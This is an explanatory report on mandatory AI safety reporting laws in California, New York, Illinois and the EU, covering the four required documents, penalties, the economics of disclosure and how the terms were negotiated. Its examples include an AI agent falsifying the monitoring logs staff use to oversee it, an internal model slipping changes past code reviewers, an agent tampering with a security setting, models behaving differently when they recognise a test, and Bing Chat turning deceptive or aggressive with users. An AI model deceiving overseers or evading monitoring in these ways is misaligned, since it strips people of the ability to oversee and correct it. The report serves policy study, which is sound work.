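# Negotiating the scope and timing of mandatory AI safety reports

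## What developers must report today, and to whom

A mandatory AI safety report describes the dangers of an AI model and how its developer handles them. The law requires the developer to publish the report or send it to a public authority. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at first published such material voluntarily, each in its own form. Some of this reporting became compulsory in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027.

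The officials who receive these reports know far less about the models than the companies that write them, and they cannot easily tell whether a report is complete. Legislators also could not foresee every event worth reporting. Developers and authorities therefore still have much to settle about what developers must report, when they must report it and how much they must explain.

California's legislators explained why they were requiring disclosure in the opening findings of the state's act, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They wanted authorities to learn promptly of emerging risks to public safety so that they could respond. They also wanted accountability, because in their view not all the major developers published safety documents consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Reports also make it possible to learn from accidents across the industry. From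 January 2027, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the incident reports, must give the legislature a yearly anonymised account of the incidents it has reviewed. The reports also supply evidence for later law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which companies the act covers.

These purposes conflict. A warning must go out before anyone fully understands the event, but learning from it requires an account of the causes, which may take weeks to put together. Publishing reports supports accountability, but a report on an unfixed weakness is safer if few people see it. These conflicts help explain why the state laws divide the reporting duty among four documents, two public and two confidential.

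### The four documents

The safety framework is a developer's standing public document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. For example, a developer might write that it tests every new model for the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that it will not release a model with that ability until certain safeguards work.

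A large frontier developer that breaks the promises in its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to publish a framework. The developer therefore writes some of the rules it must follow, and a cautious company has a reason to keep them vague, because an attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily than a vague one.

The model report covers one model and is due at or before its release. For example, a company might report that it tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, that the model broke into a practice network but failed against a hardened one, and that an outside evaluator ran some of the tests. The state laws let developers include this information in a system card or model card, the technical description that companies already publish with a new model. Smaller frontier developers must report only basic information, such as the release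 date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

The internal-use summary covers models used inside the company, including unreleased ones. Suppose an unreleased model writes much of a developer's code. Staff assess whether it could insert something that code reviewers would miss, and conclude that the risk is low as long as a person approves each change. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the authority a confidential summary of that assessment. SB 53 requires "a summary of any assessment", so on a literal reading a developer that has made no assessment need not send a summary. The framework duty partly closes this gap, because the framework must describe how the company assesses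 and manages the risks of internal use.

An incident report is a notice to an authority that a defined safety event has happened. For example, an agent working on company servers might falsify the logs that staff use to monitor it, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer would then report the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. Members of the public can also file incident reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal that they and developers use in California, which also accepts the internal-use summaries.

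### Four regimes side by side

The three state laws share a template. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat California's definitions almost word for word. A comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows that the EU takes a different approach. Its AI Act sets the duties, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

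| Regime | Who is covered | Documents due | Who receives them | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | All four | The public: safety framework, model report. Cal OES: internal-use summary, incident report | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
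| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | All four | The public: safety framework, model report. DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services: internal-use summary, incident report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | All four, plus a yearly audit report | The public: safety framework, model report. State emergency management agency: internal-use summary. That agency and the Attorney General: incident report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
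| EU AI Act (Article 55) with the Code's Safety and Security chapter | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, as a rule those above 10^25 operations | Incident report under the Act; safety framework and model report under the Code; no separate internal-use summary | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

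The American compute threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The law covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The revenue test, which includes affiliates, then separates large frontier developers from the rest. The European threshold is a tenth as high and has no revenue test, though the AI Office may exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. A young company with a strong model and few customers may therefore have to report more to the EU than to California.

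In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to do so. Those fines are modest. California's cap equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, and the biggest developers earn many times that amount. The European cap rises with turnover and would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. An American developer probably has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit than from the fine. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the state penalties.

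The three state laws differ more in who receives the reports than in how they word the duties. California and Illinois chose agencies that handle emergencies every day, which suits reports meant as warnings. New York put its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) inside a department that supervises banks and insurers and has long dealt with firms that know more than it does. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws also require developers to notify another recipient, such as the police or a public safety agency, within a day. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the New York law as requiring a developer that has called the police to report to DIGIT as well.

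New York and Illinois also require each large frontier developer to register by filing a disclosure statement, which contains no safety information. It gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. Developers must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use it by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers. The statements give the authority a list of the companies it supervises. SB 53 has no such provision, so Cal OES must work out which companies should send it quarterly summaries.

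Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A redacted version of the auditor's report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and the developer must publish that version with a summary. According to METR, the auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework and issued its model reports, not whether its models are safe. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass.

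### The status of the EU Code

Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and track and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific tasks, including sharing a safety framework with the AI Office and submitting a model report before placing the model on the EU market.

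A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta has not, but it has the same statutory duties. Article 55 requires a provider that has not signed to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses.

Meta cannot avoid reporting serious incidents by declining to sign the Code, because that duty comes from the Act. The framework and the model report come from the Code, so Meta need not file anything under those names, but it would probably have to give the Commission much the same evidence to show that it complies with the Act. Signing the Code does not establish that a company has complied. A signatory's model report must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, and officials may find the justification weak. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office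 has been able to enforce the Act against both signatories and non-signatories.

The Code also differs from the American state laws in who can read the documents. In the three states, anyone can read the framework and the model report, and no agency has to approve them. In the EU, companies send more detailed versions of both to the regulator, and the model report covers the model's architecture, its capabilities and the reasons for accepting its risks. Companies must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. EU officials may therefore know more about a model than California officials do, even though the public would learn less under EU law alone than under California's.

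### The federal position

No federal statute requires American AI developers in general to report dangerous model behaviour. In September 2026, CNA reviewed the general laws that might apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident that is material to its investors. Every state has a law requiring companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers or misdescribes its safeguards. An alarming result in a company's own tests can fall outside all of these laws if no data leaks and no investor or consumer is harmed.

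Federal measures are mostly voluntary. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord focuses largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. In early December a White House body, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. The deadline does not create a general duty to report incidents.

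Three proposals before Congress would change this, but none is law as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has the most to do with reporting. As introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, it set duties that vary with the developer's size, including model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This original version would have put the whole subject under federal control. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that it would override the frontier laws of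 California, New York and Illinois.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original backers, has since reworked it. Her outline of 19 November would preserve state laws that protect the public better than the federal rules do. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had released no bill text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

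Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This would probably have a strong but indirect effect on reporting, because applicants would want to share test results with a regulator that can refuse the licence. Once a model has been released, its developer gains little by volunteering more than the law requires.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues rank it with the MONITOR Act as the strongest and most comprehensive AI legislation so far. It would affect reporting at least through the evaluations that all three proposals include, which could give officials some of the information they must now get from developers' own accounts.

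A narrower bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which makes such legislation more likely to pass, though AP notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

California, New York and Illinois would let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, if a suitable one is adopted. In California, Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard meets the state's incident-reporting rules by complying with it, and violates the state act by breaching it. New York has the same arrangement but requires developers to send the state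 a copy of each report when they submit it to federal authorities. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires equivalent independent audits.

Any state, federal or European reporting regime has to settle which developers, models and events it covers (scope), what starts the clock and how long the developer then has to report (timing), and how much the report must contain (detail). Legislators have set some of these terms as numbers, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations, and left others to the parties. In California, a large frontier developer may set its own reasonable schedule for internal-use summaries by writing to Cal OES, while in New York, DIGIT has to agree to the schedule.

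## What the developer knows and the regulator does not

A developer that proposes a schedule for its internal-use summaries knows how often its internal models change and how worrying its latest test results were, but the officials at Cal OES who read the proposal do not. Economists call this information asymmetry. It affects every term that the law leaves open, because officials who do not know what there is to report cannot easily judge whether a proposed deadline or level of detail is reasonable.

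### Hidden facts, hidden effort and open questions

Some of what the regulator lacks is plain fact, such as a test result, a log of an agent's actions, or an incident that staff dealt with quietly. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so officials learn something even if the company tells them nothing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals. It also describes a circular problem in which an agency needs details of a model's training and use to show that the law covers it, but may have no power to demand them until it has shown this. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

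California's quarterly summaries narrow this gap, though the developer writes them and doesn't have to include the underlying data. Withheld details can matter a lot. METR thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that were not in the public version of the company's 2026 risk report.

Officials also cannot see how hard a developer looked for problems. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A developer that tries the task once will probably see the model fail, and can then truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability. A developer that tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find its flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the results depend on choices such as who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and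 whether the model has access to tools. Flaws often escape testers who have little access or money, so a report of no identified risks does not show that the risks are low.

Other facts are unknown to both sides. According to the same report, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Even if a developer handed over every log, nobody would know how the model would act in a situation unlike any test. Small samples add to the uncertainty. A safeguard that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 100 trials.

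These gaps need different remedies. A penalty for concealment may lead a developer to disclose what it already knows, but it does not make the developer search harder, and no penalty can make anyone disclose a fact that nobody knows.

### What the regulator knows and the developer does not

Governments hold relevant information too. An intelligence service may know that a group is trying to get an AI model's help with a pathogen, but may be unable to tell the developer. An agency that receives incident reports from the whole industry can see patterns that no single company can. If three developers each report that an AI agent falsified its logs, each may think its own case is unusual, while the agency can see that the problem has occurred at several companies.

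The regulator can offer developers safety information from other companies in exchange for their own. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only developers that contribute such information should receive it. Participating companies would learn about each other's risks, incidents and safeguards, while details of how a company builds its models would go only to government. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects what a developer might accept. Government specialists would also respond to reports, for example by suggesting further tests after a developer finds a new biological or cyber capability.

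The state laws offer developers much less in return. The yearly anonymised account from Cal OES will come too late to help a company with an urgent problem. A faster exchange would require an agency that can understand technical reports and keep them secret. Kolt and colleagues warned that governments would need time and skilled staff to build that capacity.

### The unravelling argument

Silence may not help a developer with bad results, for a reason that two economists set out in 1981. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller of boxes of apples who may stay silent about the number inside but may not lie. If the seller says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box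 is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of its examples is a regulated firm and its regulator.

To apply the argument to a safety test, suppose five developers run the same test of how often a model helps with dangerous requests, and get failure rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The regulator knows these five results but not which developer got which. The higher it believes a developer's failure rate is, the more heavily it inspects that developer. If all five stay silent, the regulator's best guess for each is the average, 30%.

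| Step | Results of developers still silent | Rate the regulator assumes for each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 30% | The developers at 10% and 20% |
| 2 | 30%, 40%, 50% | 40% | The developer at 30% |
| 3 | 40%, 50% | 45% | The developer at 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Nobody, because silence now reveals the result |

Each disclosure makes the regulator more suspicious of whatever is still withheld, until the regulator knows everything. Economists call this unravelling. In the end the regulator assumes that a developer withholds only very bad information, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism."

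The argument does not seem to hold fully for AI. If it did, a law against lying would be enough and nobody would need to compel reports, but California's legislators passed SB 53 partly because voluntary safety documents were patchy. In an earlier case, Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023, sometimes became deceptive or aggressive with its users. Microsoft never published a report on the incident, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The public had seen the behaviour, so outsiders mainly lacked an account of its causes.

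### Why unravelling stalls for AI

Unravelling requires claims that the listener can check. Grossman gave the example of a doctor, who can prove which medical school he attended but cannot prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Likewise, an AI developer can report that its model refused 970 of 1,000 requests in a named test, and a regulator with access to the model and the requests can check the result by repeating the test. A statement that the company's safeguards are robust does not specify a test that anyone could repeat.

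Milgrom's result also depends on a stronger condition, which is that the regulator can tell when the developer is holding something back. Outsiders rarely know how many tests a company ran, so they cannot tell whether ten published results are all of them. Milgrom also considered a listener who has time for only a limited number of facts, and found that the interested party reports the most favourable ones. A developer with 200 test results and an audience that can study ten would report its best ten. Officials would not be fooled, because they would assume that the other 190 were no better than the worst of the ten, but they would not learn how much worse those results were.

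The regulator must also know that the developer has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with bad results then says nothing and is mistaken for one with no results. Suppose the example also included five developers whose tests gave no result for technical reasons, and whose failure rates the regulator would estimate at 30%. The developers at 40% and 50% could then stay silent and be mistaken for them. The regulator would assume a rate of about 34% for all seven silent developers, which is lower than either of the two would report truthfully.

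Disclosure must also do the developer little harm. Suppose publishing a result hurts a developer as much as an increase of eight percentage points in its assumed failure rate, perhaps because the details help its rivals. The developers at 10%, 20% and 30% still disclose. The developer at 40% would improve its assumed rate by only five points, from 45% to 40%, so it stays silent, as does the developer at 50%. Moderate harm from publishing therefore hides the two most dangerous models, which the regulator most needs to know about.

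Disclosure can hurt AI companies partly because they have several audiences. A result showing that a model is excellent at finding software flaws may attract customers but alarm officials. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that a company unsure of its audience's preferences may say nothing because it cannot tell which facts the audience will consider good news.

Finally, suspicion must have consequences for the company. A buyer who suspects the worst can refuse to pay, but Cal OES cannot fine a company for seeming evasive. The Attorney General would have to prove a violation in court. European law puts more pressure on a silent company, since a developer that has not signed the Code must itself show that it complies. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) is a theoretical study of rules for regulators who know less than companies and have only limited test samples. It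 warns that placing the burden of proof on developers may make it more expensive to enter the market and so strengthen the large companies already there.

### Why unverifiable reports become vague

Economists call a developer's statement cheap talk when the regulator cannot check it and making it does not in itself leave the developer worse off. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what a well-informed sender will tell a receiver whose interests differ from its own. They found that the sender reports only which of several ranges contains the value it has observed. The ranges can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer.

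A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose an AI model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants to match the strictness of its oversight to the risk, while the developer always wants oversight to be 10 points looser than that. A developer with a risk of 60 would therefore like the regulator to believe that the risk is 50. If the regulator expected this and added 10 points to every report, the developer would subtract another 10. Each further correction would prompt the same response, so the regulator would soon learn nothing from exact numbers.

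A report with two grades can be credible. The developer says "low" for risks below 70 and "high" for risks above 70, and the regulator responds with the middle of each range, which is 35 or 85. At a risk of exactly 70, the developer would like oversight set at 60. Both responses are 25 points away from that, so it has no reason to prefer either grade. It prefers "low" below 70 and "high" above 70, so the regulator can believe both. If the developer wanted oversight only five points looser than the regulator does, three grades would be possible. If it wanted oversight at least 25 points looser, no credible report would carry any information.

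In this example, "low" covers everything from negligible risk to a risk of 70. The vagueness comes from the conflict of interest, so telling companies to write more clearly would not remove it. Banning false statements would also help little, because a statement that vague is seldom false. The regulator can do more by making claims checkable, so that the report is no longer cheap talk. It can also try to bring the two sides' interests closer, for instance by not answering every frank report with heavier oversight.

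### Whether to report an incident

The decision to report an incident is easier to calculate. Suppose an agent working inside a company falsifies its monitoring logs. Engineers fix the problem within a day, and nobody outside the company notices. The developer must decide whether to tell the authority.

Let *c* be the cost of reporting, including legal advice, staff time and lost business. Let *p* be the probability that a concealed incident comes out, and *F* the penalty if it does. Concealment costs *pF* on average, so a developer that cares only about money reports when *c* is less than *pF*.

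If *p* = 0.2, *F* = $1 million (California's maximum for a violation) and *c* = $5 million, concealment costs an average of $200,000, a twenty-fifth of the cost of reporting. To make reporting worthwhile, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million or the cost of reporting would have to fall below $200,000. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if every concealed incident were discovered, the company would pay $1 million to avoid a cost of $5 million.

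The same calculation gives very different results for other penalties. The table keeps *p* at 0.2 and *c* at 5 million, in dollars or euros, and assumes that a court or regulator imposes the maximum.

| Developer and law | Maximum penalty *F* | Average cost of concealment *pF* | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer, California | $1 million | $200,000 | No |
| Large frontier developer, later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $600,000 | No |
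| Smaller frontier developer in any of the three states | None | $0 | No |
| Provider with a turnover of €10 billion, EU | €300 million | €60 million | Yes |

The model leaves out several things that favour honesty, of which reputation is probably the most important. If the discovery of a cover-up would cost the company a further $24 million in lost contracts and trust, concealment becomes as expensive as reporting even in California. A company worth many billions could easily lose more than that. Exposure may also bring the same legal bills and lost business as reporting. If exposure costs the full $5 million on top of the fine, the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile falls from $25 million to $20 million.

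Repeated dealings also discourage concealment. A developer sends the authority documents every quarter for years, and officials who catch it hiding one incident will doubt its other documents. The chance of discovery grows over time as employees leave and talk. If the chance is 20% each year, it reaches 67% over five years. Hiding one incident may lead to several violations if the company also leaves it out of later summaries. Many companies obey the law without weighing these risks, and staff may want to warn others about a real danger.

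Other factors left out of the calculation weaken the incentive to report. An official may impose much less than the maximum fine, and a developer may tell itself that an ambiguous event does not meet the legal definition. On these numbers, California's fine seems to give a large developer little reason overall to report an embarrassing incident. The state relies mostly on reputation, conscience and the risk that an insider will talk.

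In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) studied a similar choice from the perspective of the authority that sets the fines. In their model, an offender who confesses pays a sanction *r*. One who stays silent pays a larger sanction *s* if an inspection reveals the offence, which happens with probability *p*. Offenders confess if *r* is no more than *ps*. If *s* is $1 million and *p* is 0.2, the authority can set *r* at $200,000 and every offender will confess. This doesn't make offending more attractive, because an offender expects to pay $200,000 either way.

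The authority saves money because it does not have to inspect companies that confess. If 30 of 100 companies have broken a rule and the authority inspects a fifth of all companies, it makes 20 inspections. If those 30 confess, it inspects a fifth of the remaining 70, or 14. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell also noted that reporting events such as toxic spills early can help limit the damage.

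AI incident reporting differs from their model because the state laws do not fine a developer for having an incident. This means *r* is already zero unless the report reveals another violation, such as a breach of the company's own safety framework. The developer is deterred by the losses that customers, rivals and private lawsuits can impose, which the authority does not set. The authority therefore cannot get honest reports just by lowering its fine for developers that confess. It has to reduce those other losses, raise the penalty for concealment or detect more concealed incidents.

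Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why people fail to report in practice. The reward for confessing may be too small, offenders may underestimate the danger of being caught or not realise that a rule applies, or they may know that discovery is unlikely. Their example of an unaware offender was a company that does not know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, an engineer who sees an agent behave oddly may mistake the behaviour for an ordinary software fault. A higher fine would do little to prevent that mistake, but training and clear examples might help.

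### Why developers withhold information

Much of *c* comes from four concerns that Kolt and colleagues identified. A report may reveal trade secrets to competitors, damage the company's reputation, or supply evidence for a lawsuit. A developer that reports openly while its rivals stay silent may also be mistaken for the most dangerous company in the industry.

A legal duty helps most with the concern about rivals, because it binds every covered developer at once. Addressing the other concerns requires changing who sees a report and what they may do with it. Kolt and colleagues suggested sending sensitive material only to the government bodies that need it, and removing the company's name from versions for competitors and outside experts. They acknowledged that readers may still guess the company from the tests it used. To address legal liability, they proposed safe harbours, which protect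 a company from some legal consequences of what it reports.

They also proposed a refundable deposit for voluntary reporting schemes. Each developer would pay a sum before joining and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. In the example above, a deposit has the same effect as a larger *F*. If a company stood to lose $24 million of its deposit on top of a $1 million fine, concealment would cost it as much as reporting. Unlike a fine, the deposit has already been paid, so nobody has to win a lawsuit to collect it.

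The deposit's influence shrinks as the developer gets its money back, unless the scheme holds a large sum until the end. Someone must also judge whether a late or thin report shows bad faith, and that person knows less than the developer. A deposit large enough to influence the biggest companies could keep small companies out of the scheme. Because the scheme is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide might never join.

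### The incentive not to look

A developer cannot report what it never found out, so a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing, as Kolt and colleagues warned. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), sellers test their products and disclose the results when disclosure is voluntary, but may decline to test when it is mandatory.

A regulator interprets a developer's silence differently under voluntary and mandatory reporting rules. Suppose any developer can run a test cheaply and in private. Under a voluntary rule, the regulator suspects that a developer that publishes nothing has tested its model and hidden a bad result, so developers test and publish to avoid suspicion. Under a well-enforced mandatory rule, the regulator can infer that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested. It therefore has no reason to suspect a hidden bad result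 and assumes the model is average.

With the five failure rates used earlier, the regulator would assume a rate of 30% for an untested model. Testing the model and publishing the result could move that estimate to anywhere from 10% to 50%, but the average would still be 30%. The developer would therefore pay for the test without, on average, lowering the regulator's estimate. If it fears a bad result more than it values a good one, it has a further reason not to run the test.

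The effect is probably weaker in AI than in this model, since developers also test their systems to improve and sell them. But testing whether a system can help make a weapon has little commercial value. *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey of research priorities in AI reliability and security, observes that a developer may gain from understating what its system can do if that helps it meet a regulatory standard. The survey gives this as a reason the major companies may invest too little in finding hidden dangerous abilities. The gap in SB 53 for companies that do not assess internal use adds to the problem.

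The most direct remedy is a duty to test, such as the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The Code extends risk assessment to the model's whole life. In California and New York, a large developer must review its catastrophic-risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Neither state defines extensive use, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and the developer decides which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. A company that adjusts a model every day could treat each change as too small to matter, even if together the changes make the model much more capable.

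A duty to test also has to cover how much effort goes into the testing, or a company can satisfy it with a weak test. The regulator can ask how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had and whether the testers could switch off its safeguards. These questions are easier to answer truthfully than "Was the testing adequate?", and an outside evaluator can check the answers.

Testing mainly finds dangers that somebody has already thought of. Respondents to the survey worried that unexpected abilities would be much harder to detect than suspected ones. Developers therefore also need to monitor their models in use. A company that does not log its agents' actions may never learn that one of them tampered with a security setting, and will then have no incident to report. A duty to monitor removes this advantage of not keeping logs.

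Records make both duties enforceable. If a developer must keep a dated list of every safety test it starts, including those it abandons, an auditor can compare the list with the published results and see what the developer left out. Omitting a test from the list can itself be a violation, which officials can prove without knowing what the test showed. This approach fits the "trust but verify" principle that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended to the state, along with third-party evaluation and whistleblower protections. In Illinois, a promise in the safety framework to keep such a list would give auditors something definite to inspect.

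## Where the terms are settled

A regulator can demand test records or an audit only if a law, code or agreement gives it the right to. Developers therefore try to influence those texts. They do so in four forums, where the people who can set reporting terms hear from or bargain with those the terms affect.

| Forum | Who decides | What the parties can bargain over | Fallback if they do not agree |
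|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Legislature and governor | Everything, including who must report, which events count and the penalties | Existing law continues |
| Co-drafted code | Independent experts write it and the European Commission assesses it | How companies carry out duties already in the statute | The Commission may write common rules itself |
| Agency rules and guidance | The agency, after hearing comments | Forms, procedures and any extra duties the statute allows | The agency decides alone |
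| Terms for a single developer | The developer, with or without the agency's consent | The schedule for that company's internal-use summaries | A summary every three months |

Decisions in one forum limit what the others can decide. DIGIT, for example, can design the form developers use to report incidents, but it cannot raise the maximum fine, which New York's legislature has fixed. What happens if talks fail also matters, because a party that would be content with that outcome can refuse any offer it dislikes.

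### California's bill in 2025

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required independent audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which mainly required disclosure.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 2025 hearing, describes a broader bill than the one that passed. That version would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, even if no one was harmed. Reports would have gone to the Attorney General. The committee proposed adding yearly audits from 2030 and covering only developers with revenue above $100 million.

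By September the bill was much narrower. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists thirteen changes that answered opponents' concerns. The bill no longer required audits, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Some events now counted as incidents only if they caused harm. The Attorney General could no longer update the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

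The opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Anthropic supported the bill but also spent $200,000 lobbying to influence it, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). The committee did not link specific concessions to specific groups. When the newspaper asked for records of Wiener's contacts with industry, he did not respond and legislative officials declined to release them.

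Two important changes are missing from the committee's list of concessions. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, which widens the law. The recipient of incident reports also changed from the Attorney General to Cal OES. A developer may speak more frankly to an emergency agency than to the office that can sue it, although Cal OES can pass reports to other state departments. The available records do not show who sought either change.

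The bill's terms for internal use became looser on disclosure but stricter on timing. The July version would have required developers to publish their assessments on a schedule they set themselves. The September version required only that they send Cal OES a confidential summary, by default every three months.

### New York's bill from June 2025 to March 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a form that borrowed little from California. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had already made concessions. The bill as introduced required yearly third-party audits and protected whistleblowers, but an amendment removed both before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office thought existing labour law covered most of what the whistleblower clause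 would have done.

The governor, Kathy Hochul, then had until the end of the year to act. New York governors can offer to sign a bill in return for "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature passes afterwards as a separate law. In December Hochul proposed replacing the bill's whole text with California's, almost word for word, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. She signed the original bill on 19 December after reaching a compromise with legislators, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

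The table compares the versions. The first column includes the amendments that the California committee proposed in July.

| Term | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
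| Money threshold for the main duties | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | Revenue above $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Cal OES | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | DIGIT |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

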